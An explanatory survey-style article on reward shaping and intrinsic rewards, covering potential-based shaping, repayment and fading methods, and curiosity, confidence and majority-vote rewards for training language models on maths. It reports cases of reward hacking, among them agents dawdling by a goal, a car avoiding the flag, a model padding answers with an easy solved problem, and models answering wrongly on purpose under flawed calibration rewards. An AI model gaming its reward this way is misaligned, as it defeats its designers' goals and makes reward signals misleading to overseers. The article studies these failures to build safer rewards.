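where Φ is the potential function. For an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The potential of every later state cancels in the same way. If the potentials are bounded and the task has no end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's choices cannot affect this term, because s₀ is the state it starts in.

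The argument works from any state, so for every action a,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s, and Q′ is the same quantity with the added reward. The shift is equal for all actions in a state, so their ranking stays the same. The gaps between their values also stay the same, so a nearly optimal policy for the combined reward is nearly optimal for the task.

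The side room in the earlier example gave a weighted bonus of 0.2, which made a detour look better than the direct route. The designer could replace the bonus with a potential of 0.222 for the side room and zero everywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent still receives 0.2 when it enters. When it leaves on the next step, it loses 0.222, which is discounted to 0.2 at entry. The detour's return is therefore 0.66 again, below the direct route's 0.81.

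Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. A designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards and transitions can therefore rely only on potentials.

### A good potential is a good guess at the answer

The theorem permits any potential, including useless ones. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the three-junction maze, those values were 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these potentials, every correct door gives a total reward of 0, and a wrong door immediately gives −0.81, −0.9 or −1, depending on the junction. The agent can learn whether a door is correct by trying it once, even if it has never reached the exit.

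A designer who knew these values exactly would already have solved the maze, but a rough guess can help too. On small grids, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left from the distance to the goal, allowing for moves that sometimes went astray, and this estimate sped up learning.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, showed that for some common learning algorithms, an agent that receives such rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s). The potential in effect adjusts the agent's initial estimates, and experience can correct it if it is wrong.

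### Why an ordinary exploration bonus lacks this form

Without discounting, a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged only if the added rewards around any loop sum to zero, as lecture notes from Brown University (2024) explain. A count-based bonus of 1/√n doesn't meet this condition. An agent that walks from one room to another and back receives a bonus for each visit and no penalty to cancel it, so the loop adds to its total reward until the bonus has faded.

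The bonus also depends on the agent's record of visits, but the original theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state. Allowing the potential to depend on the record does not by itself guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged, because the total bonus still depends on what the agent does.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) shows how an exploration bonus can make an agent procrastinate in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. The bonus is α/n, where n is the number of steps the agent has spent on a square in the current episode. Suppose the agent is next to the goal and has spent three steps on its square, with α = 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.995. Waiting one more step reduces the value of the goal by 0.005 but earns a bonus of 0.025/4, or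 about 0.006, so the best policy for the combined reward is to wait.

Researchers have looked for a general way to convert any added reward into one that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. An early method by Harutyunyan and colleagues appeared to do this, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that it preserves the best choice only for the first action of a run. After that, the agent may prefer actions that are worse for the task.

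### Repaying everything at the end

Episodes that end create another difficulty. After N steps, the sum of the potential-based rewards is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term depends on where the agent finishes, so an agent could gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential. Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step, whatever the state.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation), for converting ordinary bonuses into ones that leave the best behaviour unchanged. PBIM gives the bonuses as usual until the episode's final step, then subtracts them all at once. Because later rewards are discounted more, it must subtract more than it gave. For a bonus of 1 given k steps before the end, it subtracts 1/γᵏ, so the bonus's discounted total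 is zero.

At any moment, then, all the bonuses the agent might still collect cancel out, leaving only the deduction for bonuses it has already received, which no future action can change. The proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on what the agent does later in the episode. This assumption holds for visit counts and RND, but usually not for empowerment.

PBIM can guide exploration even though the whole bonus cancels, because the agent takes time to learn about the penalty that cancels it. The bonus arrives immediately after a new discovery, while the penalty comes much later and is hard to connect with any particular action, a delay that Forbes and colleagues intended. In the meantime, however, the agent may learn that the ends of episodes are bad, which is unhelpful when reaching the goal ends the episode. A second version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus,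 so that the final penalty is zero on average.

Cancelling a bonus later in an episode means subtracting more than the agent received, and in long episodes the amount becomes enormous. With a discount factor of 0.99, the subtraction must be 2.7 times the bonus after 100 steps and about 23,000 times the bonus after 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes could last 4,500 steps, the factor is greater than 10¹⁹. When Forbes and colleagues tried PBIM on that game in 2025, they observed final penalties of about this size. The agent almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point. The theorem still holds, but a neural network cannot learn from such numbers.

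### Repaying after a delay

Generalized reward matching, or GRM, shortens the loan. The designer chooses when the agent repays each bonus, provided that it repays the full amount exactly once and never before receiving it. In the simplest version, repayment comes after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that is sooner:

new bonus = iₜ − iₜ₋D / γᴰ

With a delay of D = 0, GRM subtracts each bonus in the same step it is given, so the agent receives no net bonus. With a delay as long as the episode, GRM becomes PBIM. With a delay of 10 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the amount subtracted is only about 11% larger than the original bonus. Forbes and colleagues also proved that GRM covers every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the best policies.

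They compared these methods in DoorKey, with 16 copies of the task running in parallel for 10 million steps in total. The table shows the setting with the largest bonus, where α was 0.025 and the discount factor 0.995. An episode stopped after 640 steps if the agent had not reached the goal.

| Method | Steps of training before the agent settled | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
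| No bonus | Never | 635 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62 |
| PBIM | Never | 635 |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.86 million | 36 |
| GRM, delay of 1, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 38 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.18 million | 38 |
| GRM, delay of 10, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38 |

The plain bonus helped the agent find the goal, but the agent then took longer than necessary to reach it, as the procrastination calculation predicts. With GRM at a delay of 10, the agent stopped wasting time and learned about five times as fast. PBIM, like GRM, is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but this does not ensure that the agent finds it. With one version of PBIM, the agent never learned the task, and with the other it settled on routes a third longer than necessary.

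When the discount factor was 0.99, the plain bonus did less damage and PBIM's advantage mostly disappeared. The agent with the plain bonus settled after 1.46 million steps, the two versions of PBIM after 1.67 and 2.29 million, and the agent with no bonus after 2.95 million. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easier task, the agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it has solved the task.

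The shortest delay, one step, has a different weakness. It rewards the agent for entering a new area but slightly penalises it for staying to explore. Suppose every step in the area earns a bonus of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent receives 1 on entering, then 1 − 1/0.99, or about −0.01, on every later step there.

Another test used cliff walking, a task that needs no bonus, in which the agent has to follow the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Without a bonus, the agent learned the best route in about 500 episodes, but with a plain RND bonus it took about 4,000 to do comparably well. Agents using the repayment methods that subtracted the average bonus learned nearly as fast as the agent without a bonus, so the guarantee helped here by preventing most of the slowdown.

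### Fading the bonus out

PIES (policy-invariant explicit shaping), by Behboudian and colleagues, multiplies the added reward by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero before training ends. From then on the agent learns from the extrinsic reward alone, so the added reward no longer affects which policy is best. The designer has to leave enough time after that point for the agent to unlearn any bad behaviour it picked up from the added reward.

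Forbes and colleagues tested PIES on Montezuma's Revenge with the RND bonus, and set the coefficient to reach zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly near the halfway point and never recovered. Removing a bonus does not lower the score of an agent's existing policy, so the agents must have changed their behaviour for the worse once the bonus no longer supported it.

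### Correcting only the harmful part

Repayment and fading both remove more of the bonus than necessary. A bonus equal to the extrinsic reward, for example, would double every reward and leave the best policies unchanged, yet it is not potential-based, and GRM would cancel it. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, which concerns added rewards that must leave the best policies unchanged in every possible task. A bonus can leave them unchanged in one task because it fits that task's rewards.

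ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this freedom. It leaves the bonus alone unless the bonus would change which actions the agent prefers. For each action, it calculates the gap

gap = (Vₑ + Vᵢ) − (Qₑ + i + γVᵢ′)

The first bracket is the total return the agent expects from its present state, with Vₑ for the extrinsic part and Vᵢ for the intrinsic part. The second is the total it expects if it takes this action: the extrinsic return Qₑ, the immediate bonus i, and the discounted intrinsic return from the next state. There are two rules:

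- If the action is worse for the task than the agent's current policy (Qₑ < Vₑ), it must also look worse in total. If it doesn't, ADOPS lowers the bonus until it looks very slightly worse.
- If the action is at least as good for the task, it must look at least as good in total. If it doesn't, ADOPS raises the bonus until the two totals are equal.

In the side-room example, suppose the agent chooses between the routes at its second step. The direct route is then worth 0.9, and the detour is worth 0.729 plus the bonus of 0.2, or 0.929. Given these values, ADOPS would cut the bonus to just under 0.171, which makes the direct route the better choice again. The agent would keep most of the bonus if it took the detour and would not have to give it back later, whereas a potential would have cancelled all of it.

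This calculation assumes that the agent already knows the value of the best route. In practice, ADOPS uses the agent's value estimates for its current policy, which come from separate value heads for the two rewards. These estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tried a variant called ADOPES, which starts with no correction and gradually increases it to full strength by the end of training.

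### The comparison in Montezuma's Revenge

All the agents in this comparison used PPO and the RND bonus. Burda and colleagues had capped the game's rewards at 1, but Forbes and colleagues did not, because a cap can itself change which policy is best. With a cap, collecting 1,000 points would count the same as collecting 2,000.

The table compares each method's average score with that of the plain RND bonus, which was run 20 times. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

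| Method | Runs | Score compared with plain RND | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM, two versions | 1 each | No points at all | – |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 10 | Lower | 0.031 |
| GRM, delay of 1, average subtracted | 10 | Lower | 0.009 |
| PIES | 20 | Lower | 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher | Not reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher | 0.038 |
| ADOPES, bonus halved | 20 | Higher | Not reported |

All the earlier methods with a guarantee scored lower than the plain bonus, which has none, although the difference for PIES fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES with p-values below 0.0001, but the evidence that they beat the plain bonus is much weaker. Only ADOPES had a significant advantage, and its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three variants.

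PIES's good start may also have had little to do with its guarantee. During the first half of training, it was RND with a smaller bonus, which suggests the usual bonus was too large. ADOPES with half the bonus learned faster than the other versions, which supports this explanation.

Higher scores show only that the agents learned more, so they also can't confirm that ADOPS preserves the best policy. That claim rests on the proof, which makes two important assumptions. The first is that training never settles on an "unstable" policy. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is strictly better under any mixture of the two. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learner would find such an improvement by trying nearby alternatives.

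The second assumption is that the value estimates are exact. Real agents have only approximations, so the argument also requires the estimates to converge. Convergence is hard to rely on in a game with sparse rewards. An agent that has never found the second key has no sound estimate of the value of the actions leading to it, so ADOPS can't determine which of them to protect.

### Potentials that depend on everything learned so far

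ADOPS protects the task by checking the agent's value estimates. Lidayan and colleagues instead keep the potential-based form but let the potential depend on the whole training history, h:

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

The potential can then measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is. For example, it could be the number of different states the agent has ever visited. Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the rewards from such a potential at the end of each episode, as PBIM does, because information keeps some of its value after an episode ends.

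Their first theorem covers meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm adjusts an inner agent so that it learns quickly in new tasks. The inner agent's whole lifetime counts as a single long run, so the potentials cancel as before. The best learning strategy for the combined reward is therefore also the best for the original task. As with the original theorem, no other form of added reward has this property in every setting.

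The experimenters tested this on a game with two slot-machine arms and ten pulls. One arm paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the inner agent did not know which was which. Early in training, the agents tried both arms too often, so the experimenters set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first. This helped the outer algorithm find good strategies sooner, and it still reached the best one. When they gave the agents this number directly as a reward instead, the agents kept pulling the first arm that paid out, even if it was the bad one.

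### When the potential can only rise

An ordinary agent learns one policy over many episodes, and a potential that carries over between episodes leaves a gap in the argument. Over an episode of N steps, the combined return is

G − Φ(h_start) + γᴺΦ(h_end)

where G is the extrinsic return. The last term depends on how much the agent raises the potential during the episode, so a policy could profit from raising it.

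Lidayan and colleagues close this gap by requiring that the potential have an upper limit and never decrease. Such a potential eventually has almost no room left to rise. If it can rise by at most 0.01 from now on, no policy can gain more than 0.01 from it. They prove that for any margin ε, however small, there is a point in training after which every policy that maximises the combined return comes within ε of the best extrinsic return.

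The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode can end early, the designer has to add the rewards for the missing steps at its last step. The theorem also does not specify when the safe point arrives, which may be long after the designer has stopped training.

### One hundred levers

The simplest test had a single state and 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, and the discount factor was 0.9. Once the agent has tried k levers, pulling one of them again adds a bonus of 0.9k − k, or −0.1k. Pulling a new one adds 0.9(k + 1) − k, which is 0.9 more.

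But each new lever also lowers every later bonus by 0.1, and the discounted sum of those losses is exactly 0.9. An agent that accounted for these losses would gain nothing from the bonus. The agent in the experiment, a deep Q-network, could not account for them because its one state did not show how many levers it had tried. The later losses therefore lowered its estimates for all the levers equally, and the new lever still had a higher estimate.

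Over 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents that explored only by occasional random actions, but they still settled on the correct lever. Other agents, which received a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls, kept switching between the correct lever and others. With this bonus, an agent that always pulls the correct lever earns 10 per step from the task and nothing from entropy. If it cycles through ten different levers, including the correct one, it earns an average of 1 per step from the task and about 23 from entropy, using natural logarithms.

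### The car that avoided the flag

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley to a flag. It can't drive straight up, so it must first climb the opposite slope to build momentum. The car receives a reward of −1 at each step, and the episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with no added reward and with each of three different added rewards, with ten runs per setting.

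The first added reward was four times the car's horizontal distance from the bottom of the valley. Early in training, it did get the car further up the slopes. But whenever the car was more than 0.25 units from the bottom, the added reward was greater than the penalty of 1 per step. Reaching the flag would have ended this net gain, so the agents learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the reward for being far from the bottom.

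The second version used the same distance as an ordinary potential. This removed the reason to avoid the flag, but it didn't help the agents learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this was because the car received negative rewards whenever it rolled back down, which it has to do to build momentum.

The third potential was the greatest distance the car had ever reached in training. This record never falls, so rolling back brings no extra penalty, and it has an upper limit because the track is finite. The experimenters smoothed it so that one lucky swing did not use up the whole reward. If the record was 0.2 and the car reached 0.4, the potential rose only to 0.3. With this version, agents learned to reach the flag sooner and did not learn to avoid it.

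The first reward might have been harmless if it had been smaller, whereas the guarantee for the third holds at any size. But the third took more thought, because the designers had to realise that the useful information was how far the car could get rather than where it was.

### Converting a curiosity bonus

A bonus for prediction errors can't serve as a rising potential, because the errors go up and down. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split the bonus into two parts. The first, an ordinary potential equal to the error of a fixed predictor, attracts the agent to unfamiliar states. The second is a history-based potential equal to the best accuracy the agent's model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples, and watching television can't raise that accuracy indefinitely.

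They tried this on their row of eight positions, where the original bonus had trapped the agent in front of a noisy television. Over 20 runs, agents with the converted bonus found the reward at the far end sooner than agents with no bonus, and they did not get stuck. However, the fixed predictor was written by hand. It made no error at the start, small errors at the next three positions and larger ones beyond, so it guided the agent toward the reward. The test shows that a converted bonus can be safe, but not that one with an automatically trained predictor would guide the agent as well.

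### The best policy and the speed of learning

These guarantees rule out one kind of failure, in which the agent learns to maximise the combined reward but does badly at the task. Designers add a bonus to speed up learning, but the guarantees don't ensure that it will, since even a bonus of zero satisfies all of them.

Potential-based methods leave the best behaviour unchanged by ensuring that the added reward has no total effect on the agent's choices, so the bonus can guide the agent only until it learns this. The methods subtract the bonus again after a delay. If the delay is too short, the agent may learn that the bonus has no net value before it has explored enough. Too long a delay may mislead the agent or make the subtracted amount too large to learn from. The best delay in DoorKey was 10 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a delay of 1 worked best but still performed worse than the plain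 bonus. There is no known rule for choosing the delay in advance.

Results in robotics are similar. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping rewards for teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The potential-based rewards made learning only marginally faster, but the results were less sensitive to the size of the rewards, which helps when tuning takes a lot of time or computation.

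The guarantees matter most when the agent trains long enough to come close to the best policy for its reward. The agents that avoided the flag had learned their reward well, and a safer reward would have prevented the failure. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents are usually still far from the best policy when training stops, so finding the next room matters more than keeping the best policy unchanged.

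## What happens when language models are given intrinsic rewards?

A language model learning to solve hard mathematics problems faces much the same difficulty as an agent in the maze. It writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program then compares the final answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a long solution with one mistake near the end gets 0, just as nonsense would. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy.

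The checker's verdict is the extrinsic reward. Designers often add intrinsic rewards, such as for using the right format or finding an unusual solution. Some remove the checker and train the model on its own confidence, or on how well its answers agree with each other. Removing the checker is much riskier, because the reward no longer includes an independent standard of success.

### Discounting only the correctness reward

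Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two rewards differently. They wanted models to reach correct answers with less reasoning, so they used the reward

R = γᴷe + f

Here e is 1 for a correct answer, K is the number of reasoning tokens, and f is a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the expected tags. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.90 after 100 reasoning tokens and 0.61 after 500. The format reward does not depend on the length of the response.

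Ayoub and colleagues call f intrinsic because the correctness reward alone is enough to define the best policy, while f helps the model learn to present answers in a form the checker can read. It is not an exploration bonus, and it is stationary, meaning the same response earns the same f throughout training.

They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the policies that maximise the discounted correctness reward are the most accurate and, among those, have the shortest correct solutions. With a smaller γ, a less accurate policy can earn more if its solutions are shorter. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and uses 300 tokens, while another is right 85% of the time and uses 100. With γ = 0.9999 the first earns more (0.87 against 0.84), but with γ = 0.999 the second does (0.77 against 0.67).

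Discounting shortened the average response of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 218 tokens to 170 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while accuracy stayed at 91%. Accuracy held partly because the discount was chosen to give the shortest responses without lowering training accuracy. When the discount counted every token instead of only the reasoning tokens, accuracy fell slightly, because the model sometimes left out the required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

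### Training can narrow the range of answers

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each problem, and GRPO makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. When every response is wrong, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Researchers measure the range of a model's answers with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. Training usually raises pass@1, but for large k it can lower pass@k below its value before training.

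Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that this loss begins during training. They compared a training run with drawing the same number of responses from the original model. The training run solved problems faster at first, but the original model eventually solved more. Training also produced fewer different answers to the problems it had not yet solved. Those problems provided no correctness signal, so the narrowing must have spread from the solved problems through the model's shared weights.

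### A bonus for rare answers

A maths problem has an enormous number of possible solutions, but the original models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even over many attempts. Song and colleagues could therefore use an ordinary count bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. A model could collect this bonus by writing a random number at the end of its usual reasoning. To prevent this, the experimenters left the final answer out of the update, so training reinforced only the reasoning before it.

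With this bonus, models solved more of the training problems but did not consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the bonus led models to return to wrong answers too often. A count bonus makes sense when outcomes are noisy, but a checker always returns the same result for a given answer, so one attempt is enough to rule out a wrong one.

The second version of the bonus subtracts a constant. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a bonus if the model has given it fewer than four times and a penalty if more than four. When every response to a problem is correct, the bonus is zero, because otherwise the model would lose reward for repeating a correct answer.

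A third version penalises repetition within the current group of responses and ignores history. In a group of eight, an answer that appears five times gets −4/8 = −0.5, and an answer that appears once gets 0. A model could maximise the historical bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times, and it could avoid the group penalty by giving the same eight different answers in every round.

The table shows results at the end of training on 3,840 problems. The scores are percentages averaged over four sets of competition problems and three runs.

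| Reward | Llama 8B, pass@1 | Llama 8B, pass@32 | Qwen 7B, pass@1 | Qwen 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Plain count bonus added | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

The gains in pass@1 are the clearest. Qwen's gains in pass@32 are roughly as large as the variation between runs. For Llama, the bonuses mainly reduced a late decline in pass@32. The checker-only model peaked at 47.4% during training, and none of the bonuses raised that peak.

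### A bonus for improbable solutions

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count whole solutions. They converted each solution into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most solutions landed in the same few cells, so the counts revealed little about novelty. They turned instead to the probability that the model itself assigns to its solution:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ)

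T is the number of tokens, and π(oₜ) is the model's probability for token t given the text before it. B would be 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every probability were 0.5. Each training update changes these probabilities, so the same solution can earn a different bonus later.

Random text is also improbable, which makes this bonus easy to exploit. Dai and colleagues therefore cap it at a fraction of the correctness reward:

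total = e + ω · min(|e|/κ, αB)

Suppose the weight ω is 1 and κ is 4. A correct answer then earns between 1 and 1.25, and a wrong answer scored as −1 earns at most −0.75, however unusual it is. The reward is highest for the most unusual correct answers and lowest for the wrong answers the model wrote most confidently.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the checker alone averaged 48.2% accuracy over four maths benchmarks. Adding the bonus at a constant weight left the score at 48.2%, so the bonus helped only when its weight fell during training. A steady linear decline gave 48.7%. The best schedule, which kept the weight high early on and then cut it abruptly, gave 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, but the test has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of about two problems.

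The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones. When the model was trained with the checker alone, it started with this difference in confidence but lost it during training.

### A bonus based on the model's internal features

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) add the elliptical bonus to the correctness reward. The features of a response are the activations of the model's last layer, averaged over the response's tokens. The sum covers all the responses to the same problem in the current batch, and none from earlier batches. Suppose seven of eight responses have identical features and the eighth is completely different. With feature vectors of length 1 and the constant λ set to 1, each of the seven gets a bonus of 0.125 before weighting, and the eighth gets 0.5.

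On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the same model trained with ordinary GRPO solved in 256. The bonus also prevented the usual fall in pass@k below the original model's level. The bonus-trained model's responses were less probable under the original model, which suggests that training did more than reinforce solutions the original model already favoured.

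How well this works depends on the quality of the features. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to choose a varied subset of responses to check. Stronger models almost always benefited, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse. The method also stopped helping when the sampling was very random, probably because the measure rates incoherent text as novel. This is the noisy television problem again, except that the model generates the noise itself.

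### Rewarding honest confidence

An added reward can also work against the checker's reward for correct answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) studies models that state how confident they are in each answer and earn an extra reward when that confidence is accurate. Under some of these schemes, a model can earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

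For example, let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let c be the stated confidence, and let the reward be

y + 2[1 − (c − y)²]

On a problem that the model has a 30% chance of solving, an honest attempt with c = 0.3 earns 1.88 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with c = 0 earns 2. If the weight on the second term were 1 instead of 2, the honest attempt would earn 1.09 and the wrong answer 1. Tan and colleagues give methods for constructing schemes in which a deliberately wrong answer never earns more than an honest attempt. In their experiments, models exploited the flawed schemes on some problems, but the sound schemes resisted exploitation.

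### Removing the checker

Checkers need known answers or test programs, which are expensive and do not exist for every task. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the checker with a measure of the model's confidence called self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's probability distribution for the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. With only two possible tokens, self-certainty would be 0 for a 50–50 split, 0.51 for 90–10 and 1.61 for 99–1. These values would be the same whichever token the model favoured, so self-certainty doesn't directly show which token is right.

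The other common replacement is a majority vote. The model answers a problem several times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues compared both replacements with the checker, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 7,500 maths problems. The table gives accuracy in percent on two maths tests and two programming tests.

| Training reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
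|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Checker | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Both replacements nearly matched the checker in mathematics, and self-certainty did better than the checker in programming. Such rewards can help because a model's answers are more often right when it is confident. Some of the gain may also come from learning to respond in the expected form. A smaller Qwen model, which at first produced repetitive nonsense and scored 9% on MATH500, reached 53% after training on self-certainty.

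Rewards for confidence or agreement are intrinsic, but they are not exploration bonuses, because they grow for whatever the model does often, while an exploration bonus shrinks. One variant uses the average log-probability of the model's own tokens as the reward, which is the bonus of Dai and colleagues with the sign reversed.

### Why these rewards move with the model

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the labels come from a majority vote among the responses of the model being trained, so they change as the model learns. The paper predicts that they will remain useful as long as the vote is more accurate than a single response.

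*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of repeatedly rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote. If each round of training fully optimised this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant. For example, if each round tripled the odds, an answer with a probability of 40% would rise to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real updates also raise the probability, but by less. If the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100% whether or not it is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar result.

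A language model can also learn to exploit a frozen intrinsic reward. Zhao and colleagues scored self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to raise its score by appending an easy problem that it had already solved. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer changed along with the model. The changing reward was therefore safer in this experiment, but later studies found that changing rewards also fail if training lasts long enough.

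### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority voting as the reward matched or beat training with the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

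The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response favoured very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also found early improvement followed by decline, which it attributes to a shift from too little confidence to too much.

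*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 updates on science problems with a majority-vote reward, a 3-billion-parameter model gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one response it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still answered 0. All the responses agreed, so each earned the full reward. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses, so the vote no longer provided a training signal.

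Someone who watched only the reward would have thought this run was a complete success. Researchers detected these collapses by testing the models on problems with known answers, so they still needed an external standard even though the models did not train on it. He et al. proposed using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with a real checker, and found that models that collapsed later gained more. This measure requires correct answers, although they describe it as needing none. They define collapse as the point where the reward's accuracy falls below 1%, and that accuracy can't be calculated without the correct answers.

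### Why wrong votes can still teach

Voting works even on some problems where the majority is wrong, which is puzzling if a vote only reinforces what the model already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. Each update combines the signals from many problems and changes weights that all of them share. In their measurements, a problem's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

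A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong votes. Early in training, the errors of majority voting were about as unrelated to each other as the effects of a random reward, so they largely cancelled out, while the signals from correct labels reinforced each other. Across five models, the average updates from majority voting and from correct labels pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. In one batch, the voting update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

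Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by corrupting correct labels. Flipping 30% of them at random should shrink the expected update to 40% of its size without changing its direction, and the measurements matched this prediction. When they instead flipped 30% by a common rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses correct, the update lost its original direction. Answering 0 to everything is also an error shared across problems, which may be why voting cannot correct it once it spreads. Even when training did not collapse, the model trained on correct labels finished ahead.

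Whether the model collapses also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues ran 600 updates on sets of different sizes, and the model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. In another run, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of 32 problems, yet the model still improved on other tests. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally.

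This is hard to reconcile with Wilson and colleagues' prediction that voting should fail when a model trains repeatedly on the same problems and errors accumulate. One possible explanation is that a problem stops affecting the updates once all the model's responses to it agree, which would happen quickly in a small set of problems.

### Making agreement harder to fake

One remedy is to reward agreement across different wordings of a problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer both the original problem and a rephrased version, and uses the votes on both. In experiments with three Qwen models, the accuracy of these votes stayed stable during training, while that of ordinary majority votes dropped sharply. But this method would still reward a model that answered 0 to every problem.

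He and colleagues had the model check its own work on arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Such combinations are hard to find but easy to check. The accuracy of the model's verdicts fell at around 200 updates, as it began to exploit its own checking, and then recovered. The model's true success rate on the puzzles kept rising, and it did much better than a model trained on a confidence reward. The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% to above 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version improved with only one of them.

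## Would an AI trained with a curiosity reward go on valuing novelty?

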